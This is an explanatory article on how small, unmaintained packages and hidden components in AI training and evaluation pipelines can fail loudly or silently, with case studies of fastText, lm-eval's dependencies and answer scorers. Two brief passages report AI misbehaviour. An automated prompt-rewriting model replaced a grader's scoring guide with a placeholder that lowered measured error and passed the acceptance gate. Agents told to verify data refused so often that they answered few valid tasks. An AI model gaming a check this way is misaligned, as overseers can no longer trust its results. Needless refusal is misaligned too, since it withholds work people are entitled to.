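# Small, Unmaintained Software Components in AI Training and Evaluation

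## What is a hidden single point of failure in an AI pipeline?

A single point of failure is a component whose fault affects everything that relies on it, because there is no independent alternative. AI developers train and test models with pipelines, which are long chains of programs that each work on the output of the one before. Some components of these pipelines are small and obscure, such as a parser that strips the layout code from web pages, a word list, or a few lines of code that search a model's reply for its final answer. One person may maintain such a component in their spare time, or nobody may. A single point of failure is hidden when the people who rely on it do not know that they do, or when its results can go wrong without anyone noticing.

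### From web page to training batch

Suppose someone posts a recipe on a Portuguese website. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, saves the page in an archive file along with its navigation menus, advertisements and layout code. Many AI developers get these files from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes them for anyone to use. A text extractor then keeps the main text and discards the rest. If it misclassifies the ingredient list as a navigation menu, it deletes the list, and every later program runs normally on what remains.

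*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which documents a set of open Portuguese language models, lists the steps that follow. A language identifier estimates the text's language. The Tucano developers ran two identifiers in turn and set a cut-off of 0.87 on the second one's score. Quality filters remove pages that look like junk, and a deduplicator removes repeated text.

The remaining text goes to a tokenizer, which turns it into the numbered pieces (tokens) a language model reads. *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, kept the tokenizer of the previous generation, which derives from one of OpenAI's. Finally, a data loader reads the tokens, orders them and passes them to the model in batches. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 and batches of about 4 million. By then the recipe is a fragment of one batch among roughly one and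 a half million, and nobody is likely to look at it again.

Different teams share much of this chain. The Tucano developers skipped the extraction step for datasets from Hugging Face, a platform where people exchange models and data, because others had often cleaned the text already. They also left older crawls alone, because processing the same pages again would have wasted computing power. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean that an extractor another team ran, perhaps years ago, determines what text the new model is trained on. Running a second extractor over the same pages would expose the first one's mistakes, but teams that reuse the data avoid that work.

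### From test question to published score

Testing a model also depends on a chain of components. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an arithmetic question about the total cost of Rory's delivery order of sandwiches, chips and cookies, with a 20% fee and a $5 tip. The correct answer is $29. A question like this is stored with its answer as a line in a dataset file, usually on a hosting service. An evaluation harness, the program that sends test questions to a model and computes scores, fetches the file. A template adds instructions to the question, and the tokenizer converts the result to numbers. A serving framework, software for running a trained model efficiently, then produces the reply.

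The reply is a paragraph of working, so a scorer has to find the final figure and compare it with the answer key. For questions with free-text answers, the scorer may count overlapping words or ask another language model for a grade. These rules can be crude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an account of failures in automatic grading, describes a system that accepted an extracted passage only if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.50. As a result, the system failed answers that people judged correct.

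The harness averages the marks, and those averages often go into further averages. The larger Olmo 3 base model scored 80.6 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 61.2 on a GSM8K variant and 43.8 on MATH, a harder set. *Olmo 3* averages these into a mathematics score of 61.9. If the scorer rejected enough correct answers to lower the GSM8K score by 15 points, the mathematics score would fall by 5, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell whether the scorer was faulty or the model was weaker.

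### Packages, registries and maintainers

Most teams don't write all these programs themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Packages come from a registry, a public service that stores and distributes them. PyPI is the registry for Python, the main language of AI research, and npm is the one for JavaScript. A package that a program needs to run is called its dependency. Packages have dependencies too, and installing a package also installs these transitive dependencies, which the user didn't choose.

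The number of dependencies grows quickly. In its advisory on package managers, ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of express, a popular JavaScript toolkit for web servers. Installing it brings in about 27 direct dependencies and 68 packages in all. Much of that code never runs in a given application, so a long list of dependencies overstates how many of them could do harm, but finding out which ones matter takes some analysis.

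Dependencies are also concentrated in a small share of packages. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) summarises a study of seven package registries between 2012 and 2016. Fewer than 30% of packages had other packages depending on them, and fewer than 17% of those depended-on packages accounted for over 80% of all dependencies. More than half of the top-level packages had dependency trees at least three levels deep. The study did not include PyPI, so the exact shares may not carry over to AI software.

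A maintainer is a person with the right to change a project's code or to publish new versions of it. Someone can hold either right without the other (Andrew Nesbitt, *Package manager glossary*, 2026). The code is usually in a repository on a site such as GitHub, while the registry keeps its own list of accounts that may publish. People who install from the registry therefore don't get a fix made in the repository until an account on that list publishes it.

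Users can protect themselves against unexpected changes by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of each dependency. Many pin only the packages they chose and let the versions of transitive dependencies vary. A lock file pins those too by recording the exact version of everything installed. However, pinning also preserves old faults, and it does not help if the pinned version is no longer available.

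### Small, unmaintained and critical

A package is small if it contains little code. It is unmaintained if nobody with publishing rights responds to reports or releases fixes, and critical if its failure would break many other things. Discussions of fragile software often treat these three properties as one.

Small size and a lack of recent changes are poor evidence that a package is in trouble. In *Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), Nesbitt observes that many heavily used packages are forty lines long and finished, so years without a change may mean only that nothing needed changing. He asks instead whether anyone would respond to a reported problem. He calls a repository dead if its owner has archived it, or if people filed issues or proposed changes in the past year and nobody with the power to act did anything. If nobody has filed anything and there is no other activity, he calls it unknown.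 Some packages are small, heavily used and unmaintained, such as fast-deep-equal, a JavaScript utility with millions of dependent repositories and no maintainer activity in years.

A package's popularity doesn't show whether anyone maintains it. Researchers often measure importance by applying PageRank, a formula for ranking web pages by the links between them, to the links between packages. Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Centrality is not vitality* that this measures a package's position in the network, but not how much risk a particular user takes on, whether anyone still runs the publishing account, or how easily the user could switch to another package. An abandoned package keeps its high rank for as long as other packages list it as a dependency. About one in eight of the repositories for the most-used packages was dead by his test in 2026.

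How much a lack of maintenance matters depends on what the package does. A function that compares two values can stay correct indefinitely, but a web-page extractor needs updates as websites change, and a scorer needs them when newer models phrase their answers differently. Security risk also varies among discontinued packages. ENISA cites crypto-js, which has millions of weekly downloads and no known vulnerability, and node-serialize, which has a critical flaw and no fixed version. An otherwise harmless unmaintained package may also force everyone who installs it to use old versions of another package, if those are the only versions it accepts.

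### How projects fall silent

*Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* (Nesbitt, May 2026) catalogues the ways a project can become unmaintained. Most commonly, the maintainer moves on without telling anyone. Issues pile up, and for a long time outsiders cannot tell whether the maintainer has left or is on holiday. A maintainer may also have to stop because a new employer forbids outside work or a grant runs out.

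Research software can lose its maintainer when a graduate student writes a tool for a thesis and then graduates. Nobody left in the laboratory knows the code or would earn any credit for maintaining it, but other researchers keep citing the paper. Nesbitt adds that projects often stall when the one person who understood the algorithm leaves, particularly in numerical and parsing code, and AI pipelines contain a lot of both.

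Companies also orphan projects when they release a tool and then lay off or reassign its team. The company's logo stays on the project page, but the last people with administrative rights have gone, and often nobody left at the company knows that the company owns the project.

Archiving a repository is more considerate than deleting it, because it marks the repository as closed and lets visitors see that the work has stopped. The package still installs as before. Deleting a repository doesn't necessarily stop installation either. Nesbitt (2026) reported in November, in *Weekend at Bernie's II*, that seven deleted repositories behind critical packages had belonged to a single developer. The packages still install from npm, where six of the seven list the same account as their only maintainer.

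An active project can also be unable to publish releases. Developers may be fixing bugs every week while the only account with publishing rights belongs to someone who has disappeared or lost the device needed to log in. Users can read the fixes in the repository but can't install them from the registry. Volunteers who want to take over have to go through the registry's procedure for abandoned packages, which Nesbitt says routinely takes longer than copying the project and renaming it. Activity counts don't reveal this problem, nor do they identify projects in which every recent change came from an automatic updating tool.

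### Loud failure, quiet failure and tampering

In a loud failure, the program stops or shows an error. The best-known case involved left-pad, an 11-line JavaScript function that adds characters to the left of a piece of text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also had a package named kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. npm, the company that ran the package registry, sided with Kik. Its own account, *kik, left-pad, and npm* (2016), describes what followed. On 22 March 2016, Koçulu withdrew all 273 of his packages, including left-pad. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began to see hundreds of failed installations a minute. InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016) lists Babel, Atom, Ember and React Native among the much larger projects that broke.

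Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes, but as version 1.0.0. Babel and Atom got left-pad through another package, line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3, so their installations kept failing. npm had to restore the original from a backup, and the disruption lasted two and a half hours. Most registries have since restricted removals, although PyPI still allows them with a warning. Despite the alarm, the failure was fairly benign because everyone affected knew at once and the error message named the missing package.

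Tampering means that somebody changes a component on purpose. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install from someone else. In 2018 the developer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, handed it to a volunteer, who then added code that stole from cryptocurrency wallets. Another outsider spent two years winning the trust of the overworked solo maintainer of xz, a compression tool, and then shipped a release with a backdoor. Nesbitt notes that both projects looked healthier than before during this time, because the newcomer was doing the work. Tampering overlaps with the loud and quiet categories because it describes a cause and they describe symptoms. Koçulu acted deliberately and caused a loud failure, but an intruder usually wants a quiet one.

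A quiet failure changes results without stopping the program or showing an error. In the question about Rory's order, a fault in vLLM, a widely used serving framework, led a model to answer $100 instead of $29, in the same neat step-by-step layout as the correct reply. According to Gu and colleagues, the fault cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by nearly 30%. No warning appeared, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. Gu and colleagues examined 70 resolved faults of this kind in two serving frameworks. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks. They searched for faults that users had already reported, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many remain unnoticed.

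Research pipelines are more exposed to silent failure than most software because researchers do not know in advance what a model will score, so a wrong score can go unnoticed. When a shop's checkout charges the wrong price, customers report it because they know what the price should be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also shows that the same fault can stop one program but produce a wrong result in another. When a grading model returned correct content in an unexpected structure, some setups halted and others recorded a pass rate of 0%. Programmers have good reason to prefer code that continues after an error, since a crash near the end of a long run wastes all the work before it.

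The problem also affects models that fetch data from other software. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested models on counting tasks where the service supplying the records sometimes returned bad data without an error. Models told to check the data themselves gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time, but they refused to answer so often that they got just 20.4% of the tasks with good data right. A reliable check needed extra queries to the service because, as the paper puts it, "a silently wrong count looks like a right one."

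A fault can even look like an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which one model graded answers, another repeatedly rewrote the grader's instructions, and an automatic gate kept whichever version produced grades closest to those given by humans. The rewriting model once replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies no longer had the expected format, so the program that read them recorded every grade as a 3 without reporting an error. The human grades happened to be closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the grader had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The gate accepted the placeholder version, and the mistake went unnoticed until a human audit found it.

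## Which small components do training and evaluation rest on?

Training frameworks, evaluation harnesses and the other large programs in a pipeline mostly have active teams, but many of the small packages they install do not. One package guesses what language a text is in, another turns "forty-two" into 42, and another counts the words two sentences share. Some of these have had no release for years, although people download them hundreds of thousands of times a week.

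### Crawls, text extractors and word lists

Common Crawl is large and maintained, but many teams start from it, so pages it misses are often missing from their data too. Developers who need other pages write programs called scrapers to download particular sites, and have to repair them when those sites change.

Three open-source extractors, jusText, trafilatura and Resiliparse, are common choices for the next step. jusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, how much of its text is links, and how many of its words are very common ones such as "the" and "of", which are much rarer in navigation menus than in ordinary prose. The method works well for articles, but the recipe's ingredient list can score much like a menu because it also consists of short lines with few common words. jusText also needs a separate list of common words for each language.

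EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used jusText to extract text from web pages for the Pile, its 2020 training set. Hugging Face chose trafilatura for FineWeb, and the DataComp-LM project chose Resiliparse. trafilatura applies its own rules and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText, when those rules work badly. It installs jusText as a dependency, so comparing the two isn't a fully independent check. All three extractors began in academic research. jusText started as a doctoral project, and another developer later took over its maintenance.

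Some components are as small as a list of blocked words. To build C4, a widely used training set, Google removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. Such a list is a plain text file that anyone can copy into a pipeline. A scan of installed packages won't find the copy, and corrections to the public list won't reach it.

### What fastText does

After extraction, many pipelines run a language identifier, and for years the usual choice has been fastText. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, released this library in 2016 for turning words into vectors (lists of numbers) and for classifying text. To classify a text, fastText breaks it into words and short runs of letters, looks up a vector for each, and averages them. It then uses the average to compute a probability for every possible label. Letter runs help because many are typical of only a few languages. For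 example, "ção" is common in Portuguese and rare elsewhere. The calculation needs so little computing power that it can run on billions of pages without special hardware.

Meta also distributes a ready-made language classifier. According to fastText's *Language identification* page, it recognises 176 languages and was trained on text from Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences) and SETimes (a news source). The full version is 126 MB, and a slightly less accurate compressed version is 917 kB. Both require UTF-8 text, so if an earlier program decodes a page wrongly, the classifier receives garbled text.

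FineWeb uses a cut-off of 0.65 for English. Developers can also train a fastText classifier on their own labelled examples, as DataComp-LM did to select pages for quality. A pipeline like that relies on one library both to identify a page's language and to assess whether the page is good enough to keep.

### How fastText broke

Meta archived the fastText repository on 19 March 2024, so outsiders could no longer report faults or propose changes there. The *fasttext* record on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, shows 361 changes to the code over the project's life, about 78% of them by five early developers. Development had already slowed before the archiving, with eight changes in the last year on record, each by a different person. The repository still has 555 open issues.

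In June 2024, three months after the archiving, NumPy's developers released version 2. NumPy is the standard Python package for working with arrays of numbers, and fastText uses it to return its probabilities. The last line of fastText's prediction function builds a NumPy array with the setting "copy=False". In NumPy 1 this setting avoided copying the data where possible, but NumPy 2 raises an error if a copy is necessary. fastText's probabilities need copying, so its predictions fail with an error with NumPy 2.

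The repair just replaces one function call with another that copies only when it has to, but the repository was archived and couldn't accept the change. fastText's developers had also listed NumPy as a dependency without excluding future versions, so a fresh installation could fetch NumPy 2, appear to succeed, and then fail at the first prediction. fastText kept working for teams that had pinned NumPy 1. Its command-line version also kept working because it doesn't use NumPy for predictions.

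The failure raised an error, with a message that linked to NumPy's instructions for fixing it. Users could keep NumPy below version 2, edit the line themselves, or install someone else's copy of fastText. By mid-2025 PyPI had several such copies, which Ecosyste.ms lists with their monthly downloads. The original package had 1.25 million. fasttext-wheel, a precompiled copy that users can install without building the C++ code, had 3.58 million, or about 74% of all fastText downloads from PyPI. It has one maintainer and has had only one version. fasttext-numpy2-wheel, a copy named for the NumPy fix, had 2,485. Download counts include automatic reinstallation by testing systems, so they don't show how many people use each copy, but they do suggest that most installations no longer came from the original package.

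IBM's *lingua-language-detector-2.2.0 metadata and description* page describes another language identifier, Lingua, and lists CLD 2, CLD 3, Langid, Simplemma and langdetect as alternatives. Switching identifiers can change which pages survive filtering, because the tools cover different languages. fastText covers Basque, Galician and Icelandic, but langdetect, which covers 55 languages, does not. langdetect would have to give a Galician page some other label, probably Portuguese or Spanish. Newer classifiers cover more languages than fastText's own, but some still need the old library. One of these is GlotLID, which Hugging Face used for its multilingual FineWeb2. GlotLID replaces Meta's language model file but runs on fastText, so it has the same problem with NumPy.

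Now that the library is archived, any new version of Python, NumPy or an operating system can break it, and users depend on volunteers to repair it. The original classifier is as accurate as before because its model file hasn't changed.

### Tokenizers and data loaders

A tokenizer consists of a file that lists pieces of text and their numbers, and a library that applies the file. The common libraries are Hugging Face's tokenizers, Google's SentencePiece and OpenAI's tiktoken. All three have large companies behind them, so they are poor examples of neglected software. But developers reuse the files for years, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and they can't easily replace a flawed one because a model must run with the tokenizer it was trained with.

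Teams usually use the data loader from a training framework such as PyTorch or write their own. PyTorch has many contributors and frequent releases. A team's own loader may have only one author, and it never appears in a registry where outsiders could count its users or report a fault. Errors in a loader, such as repeating or skipping examples, can change what a model learns without stopping the run.

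### The harness and its 14 dependencies

Evaluation depends more visibly on small packages, because the main harnesses are open source and publish lists of the packages they install. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, is one of the most widely used. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) page describes more than 60 standard benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks. It lists NVIDIA, Cohere and Mosaic ML among the organisations that use the harness internally, and describes the harness as the backend for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

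*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers built the shared harness. Researchers who adopt a benchmark usually have to rewrite the testing code for their own models, and small details that matter get lost each time. For example, nearly every question in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, has four options, but one has five, and a program that assumes four will mishandle it. With a shared harness, each test needs careful implementation only once, but the harness is also a single point of failure.

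The harness itself is well maintained. EleutherAI released version 0.4.11 on 13 February 2026 and version 0.4.12 on 11 May, and has published a preview of 0.5, a large redesign. Ecosyste.ms counted 59 code contributors by September 2025. The maintainers also fix faults that affect results. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* page lists corrected dataset locations for several benchmarks and a change that brought one model's score on a programming test into line with the official figure.

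Version 0.4.12 declares 14 direct dependencies: datasets, numpy, evaluate, jinja2, pytablewriter, rouge-score, sacrebleu, scikit-learn, sqlitedict, dill, word2number, more_itertools, typing_extensions and tqdm. Several of these, including NumPy, scikit-learn and Hugging Face's datasets, are major projects with regular releases. Optional groups add packages for particular models or tests. DepScope, a service that rates packages, lists 91 dependencies on its *lm eval* page, but some packages appear several times.

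EleutherAI sets a minimum version for six of the 14 dependencies and no maximum for any. Two researchers who install the same version of lm-eval a year apart can therefore get different versions of these dependencies, unless they use a lock file. Like fastText's declaration, EleutherAI's allows future versions that nobody has tested. But a maximum could stop users from getting security fixes or from installing lm-eval alongside newer software.

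### Four small packages

Three of the 14 dependencies are small packages with no release since 2022 or earlier. A fourth package, langdetect, belongs to an optional group. The number of people who can publish each one is hard to establish. For word2number, DepScope's *word2number* page lists one maintainer, while the *word2number* page from Snyk, a security company, lists three. For sqlitedict, DepScope's *sqlitedict* page lists one, while Socket, another security company, lists two. Socket's text describes the last release as less than a year old, so its count must date from 2023 or earlier.

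| Package | What it does | Latest release | Maintainers listed | What a fault could do to a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2number | Turns number words into digits | June 2017 | 1 or 3 | Fail correct answers that a model spells out |
| langdetect (optional) | Guesses the language of a text | May 2021 | 1 | Misjudge whether a model replied in the right language |
| rouge-score | Measures the overlap between two texts | July 2022 | 1 | Shift results on every test that uses the measure |
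| sqlitedict | Stores data in a file between runs | December 2022 | 1 or 2 | Supply the wrong saved reply for marking |

word2number is the oldest. Its last release came almost nine years before the version of the harness that installs it, and Snyk counts 40 open issues and nine proposed changes waiting for a decision. People still download it about 298,000 times a week. PyPI's *Word to Number* page shows it converting "two point three" to 2.3 and "one hundred thirty-five" to 135. It handles only positive numbers, up to 999,999,999,999, and rejects text in which it finds no number word.

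English number words haven't changed since 2017, so word2number may need no further updates. But it could still fail on input its author didn't expect, such as a negative number or a long sentence around the answer. A fault would also affect models unequally. If two models both count nine objects and one writes "9" while the other writes "nine", only the second answer needs conversion. A faulty converter would lower the second model's score because of how it writes numbers, and a reader might conclude that it was worse at counting.

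rouge-score implements ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a model's text with a reference text. PyPI's *Python ROUGE Implementation* page includes a usage example that shows how the measures work. The reference is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and the candidate is "The quick brown dog jumps on the log." ROUGE-1 counts shared words. The sentences share six, counting "the" twice, which is 6/8 of the candidate (the precision, *P*) and 6/9 of the reference (the recall, *R*). The usual summary figure is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which here gives 0.71. ROUGE-L instead counts the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both sentences. That series is "the, quick, brown, jumps, the", so *P* is 5/8, *R* is 5/9 and the figure falls to 0.59.

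A wrong ROUGE score is hard to recognise because one pair of sentences can have several legitimate scores. ROUGE-L has two versions, one that ignores line breaks and one that treats them as sentence boundaries, and an optional setting strips word endings before the comparison. The developers of rouge-score wanted to reproduce the original Perl program because other Python versions gave different results. They had to leave out the original's option to ignore about 600 common words, because the word list came from another package that no longer exists and no clear licence allowed them to redistribute it.

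A second package has almost the same name. In *rouge 1.0.1*, pltrdy (2021) warns that its results may differ slightly from those of the official program. Two papers can therefore both report "ROUGE-L" scores computed with different packages, and readers can tell only if the papers name the packages. rouge-score has the stronger claim to match the original, and Google is its listed author, although its page carries a disclaimer that it is not an official Google product. It has about 797,000 downloads a week, according to DepScope's *rouge-score* page.

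Automatic health ratings aren't enough to determine which of these packages deserves concern. DepScope gives rouge-score 47 points out of 100 and advises caution, but it describes word2number and sqlitedict as safe to use despite their lower scores of 46 and 42. It also lists a medium-severity security flaw in sqlitedict.

sqlitedict lets a program save data to a file and read it back later. This is useful in a harness, which can store a model's replies so that an interrupted run doesn't have to start again. PyPI documents two ways to lose data without an error. By default, sqlitedict discards new entries unless the program explicitly commits them, and it doesn't notice when a program alters an entry that it has already read. A setting that commits automatically prevents the first mistake. A missing reply would usually do little harm in an evaluation, because the harness could ask the model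 again. An outdated or mismatched reply would be worse, since the scorer would correctly mark an answer that the model hadn't given to that question.

sqlitedict's code last changed on 7 December 2022. Ecosyste.ms recorded 38 open issues in April 2026 and shows about 1.56 million downloads a month. The sqlitedict repository is not archived, so the owner could still accept a repair. The security flaw is in how sqlitedict reads stored data. It matters mainly to people who open files from sources they don't trust, and most researchers create their own cache files.

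### IFEval and langdetect

langdetect has a more direct role, in a test called IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to measure whether models follow instructions without relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on other language models, which may be biased. Their solution was to use instructions that a short program can check. Inspect Evals' *IFEval* page, from the UK government's collection of tests, counts 25 types. One prompt asks for a summary of at least 300 words about a medieval count, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A program can count the words and search for commas with little room for error.

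An instruction to reply in a particular language is harder to check, because a program has to guess what language the reply is in. The AUR page for *python-lm-eval 0.4.12-1* (2026), the harness's Arch Linux package, lists langdetect among the optional dependencies for IFEval, along with nltk, a much larger language-processing toolkit, and immutabledict, which stores fixed tables of values. IFEval doesn't use a grading model, but part of its score depends on a statistical guess by langdetect, a much older and simpler program.

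In *langdetect 1.0.9*, Danilak (2021) describes the language-detection package as a direct Python translation of a Java library as it stood in March 2014. He warns that it can give different results each time it runs on a text that is too short or ambiguous. In an example from his documentation, langdetect gives the phrase "Otec matka syn" ("father, mother, son") a 57% probability of being Slovak, 29% Polish and 13% Czech, although the phrase is equally correct in Slovak and Czech. Users can make the results repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random process, but the repeated answer may still be wrong.

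This is probably a small problem for most IFEval replies, because several paragraphs of Hindi or German give a language identifier plenty of evidence. Very short replies, mixed-language replies and replies in closely related languages are riskier, because the same text could pass in one run and fail in the next.

langdetect isn't abandoned in the strict sense. Ecosyste.ms' *langdetect* page shows that in the year to mid-2025 somebody accepted one outside change, and the few new issues that closed did so within minutes. The repository still had 70 open issues, and the single account listed for PyPI had published nothing since 2021. Anyone who installs langdetect in the usual way therefore gets the 2021 code, without the later change. It had about 7.4 million downloads in a month, far more than the other three packages in the table.

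Other harnesses can share the same dependency. Stanford's HELM has required exactly version 1.0.9 of langdetect for one optional group of tests. IFEval is available in several harnesses, including lighteval 0.13.0, Hugging Face's collection of more than 1,000 tests, which also includes a French version of IFEval. Repeating IFEval in a second harness can reveal a fault in the first one's code, but not a fault in langdetect if both harnesses use it.

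### Answer parsers, dataset hosts and hosted classifiers

Some of the most important components don't appear in any dependency list. The part of a scorer that finds the answer in a model's reply is often a single search pattern in a test's configuration file. It has no release date or maintainer, so its condition depends on whoever last edited the test. In the preview of version 0.5 of the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, according to its PyPI page, a filter extracts the answer, a scorer marks it, and later steps combine repeated attempts and average the results. Built-in scorers compare multiple-choice options, look at the first token of the reply or apply a search pattern. Separating these steps makes the extraction step easier to find and test. EleutherAI advises users of commercial chat models to look at a few replies before a full run to confirm that extraction and scoring work.

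A search pattern isn't enough to check mathematical answers, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. lm-eval has an optional dependency group that includes SymPy, an algebra package that can test whether two expressions are equal, and antlr4-python3-runtime, which helps SymPy read written formulas. SymPy is a large project with many contributors, but a score can still be wrong if the formula reader fails on a correct answer before the comparison begins.

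Dataset hosts are services rather than packages. Harnesses usually fetch test questions by name from Hugging Face, so a dataset that moves or disappears can stop an evaluation. Even lm-eval, an active project, has had to fix dataset locations for medical tests and for GLUE, an older set of language tests. A missing dataset normally causes an obvious error. But if the owner edits the questions and keeps the name, the harness can load the new version without warning, and scores from before and after the edit aren't comparable. Users can prevent this by pinning the dataset's revision as well as their packages.

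Hosted classifiers give users even less control. A researcher sends text to a company's server and gets back a score, as with Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. The researcher can't inspect or copy the model, and the company can change or withdraw it while the researcher's code stays the same.

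## How are critical but unmaintained components found, and how many are there?

Researchers looking for fragile components have to work out how much other software relies on each one and whether anybody would repair it. Champion and Hill, whose research Mens and Decan summarise, use "underproduction" for projects that get less maintenance than their users need. Reliance is easier to measure than maintenance, because most packages publish a list of their dependencies.

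### Building a dependency graph

A dependency graph is a network with one point for each package and an arrow from each package to every package it needs. Researchers build the graph from manifests, the files in which developers list a package's dependencies. PyPI publishes these lists, so researchers can collect them for the whole registry without installing the packages.

Gao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, searched PyPI for every package that needs TensorFlow or PyTorch, the two main frameworks for training neural networks. They downloaded the metadata of 354,636 packages as of November 2021 and recorded which versions of its dependencies each release accepted. They then looked up the packages that listed TensorFlow as a dependency, then the packages that listed those packages, and so on until they found no new ones. They found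 2,567 packages in the TensorFlow supply chain and, through a similar search, 3,278 in the PyTorch supply chain.

A team checking its own pipeline would search in the opposite direction. Starting from lm-eval, it would first find the 14 packages in that tool's manifest, then the packages those need, and so on.

Manifests sometimes list packages that the code never uses. Gao and colleagues found that 93.3% of the packages they sampled from the TensorFlow chain and 98.8% of those from the PyTorch chain imported the dependencies they listed. Researchers can also search the code for import statements, but this causes other errors. A package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry (scikit-learn appears as "sklearn"), and a repository's test files may import packages that ordinary users never install. When Gao and colleagues inspected 100 packages from an earlier study that relied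 on import statements, 27 had imports in their repositories that their released versions didn't require.

Most manifests also accept a range of versions, so a dependency graph shows which versions users could install, not which one a given user has. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed the manifests of 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655 required a dependency version with a known security flaw, while 141,044 (37%) allowed one. To find out which version a particular pipeline runs, a researcher has to check its lock file or the machine itself.

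### Direct and transitive dependents

Suppose there are ten evaluation suites, each a collection of tests for language models. Seven use a harness, H, which needs a parser, P, to find the answer in a model's reply. The other three call P directly.

H has seven direct dependents, all of them suites. P has only four, the other three suites and H, so a ranking by direct dependents puts H first. But the seven suites that use H also depend on P through it, so a fault in P can affect all ten suites, compared with seven for a fault in H.

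Download counts don't reveal this structure. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) compared PyPI downloads with PageRank, which measures a package's position in the graph. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Tsakpinis and colleagues wanted to know which packages most deserve support, so they combined position with maintenance. Their formula for the impact of a package *p* is

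*E*(*p*) = Δ*m* × *R*

where *R* is the number of packages that depend on *p* directly or transitively, including *p* itself, and Δ*m* is the change in its maintenance score. The score runs from 0 to 10 and comes from OpenSSF Scorecard, an automatic rating tool that looks at code changes and issue activity in the past 90 days.

In the example, *R* is 8 for H and 12 for P. Suppose H is busy and scores 9, while P scores 1. Raising both scores to 10 would have an impact of 1 × 8 = 8 for H and 9 × 12 = 108 for P, so an organisation that could support only one project should choose P. If both scores fell to 0, the loss would be 9 × 8 = 72 for H and 1 × 12 = 12 for P, because P was barely maintained already. The researchers therefore ranked packages under both scenarios and combined the top packages from each list.

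They applied this method to 718,750 PyPI packages in February 2026. About 0.1% of the packages (730) accounted for roughly 80% of the impact, and 311 of these 730 (42.6%) were counted as having a single maintainer. The researchers counted a project this way if its repository belonged to a personal account, although several people can work on such a repository. They also gave every dependent equal weight, whether it was a hobby project or a harness behind a public leaderboard. A more basic problem is that the 90-day score can't distinguish small components that are finished from those that are neglected, since both will score close to zero. The method is useful for making a shortlist, but somebody still has to check each package on it.

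### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. The name comes from the idea of a truck hitting them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example of the concern from 1994, when a member of Python's mailing list reported that people at a meeting had objected to using the language because it depended so heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

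Avelino and colleagues estimate the number from a project's version history. They list its source files, leave out code that came from elsewhere, merge accounts that seem to belong to the same person, and trace who changed each file. They then calculate how well each developer is likely to know each file:

*score* = 3.293 + 1.098 *FA* + 0.164 *DL* − 0.321 ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes the developer made, and *AC* is the number of changes by everyone else. To count as an author of the file, a developer needs a score of at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

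Suppose Ana created a file in parser P and later changed it five times, while Bruno changed it three times. Ana scores 4.77 and Bruno 3.21, so Ana is the file's only author. The last step removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author left. If P has ten files and Ana is the only author of six, removing her leaves four files with an author, so P's truck factor is 1.

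Of the 133 popular GitHub projects in the study, 65% had a truck factor of 1 or 2. The researchers asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor. The method seems better at finding the people who know the code than at predicting what would happen if they left.

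The truck factor also depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included its thousands of installation recipes, most of which came from outside contributors, and 2 when they left the recipes out. An evaluation harness could have the same pattern if many people contribute tests but only a few understand the code that runs and scores them.

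The truck factor is less informative for very small packages. A package with one file and one author always has a truck factor of 1, whether the author replies within an hour or left years ago. The formula doesn't use dates, and it measures who knows the code, not who has the right to publish a release. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI tools complicate the measure. These tools now write some of the code that a version history credits to a developer, who may not know that code as well as the formula assumes.

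### Telling abandoned packages from finished ones

Many teams check their dependencies by comparing the installed version with the latest release. An abandoned package passes this check once a team has its last version, because no newer one will appear. For example, a copy of word2number installed in 2017 still counts as up to date.

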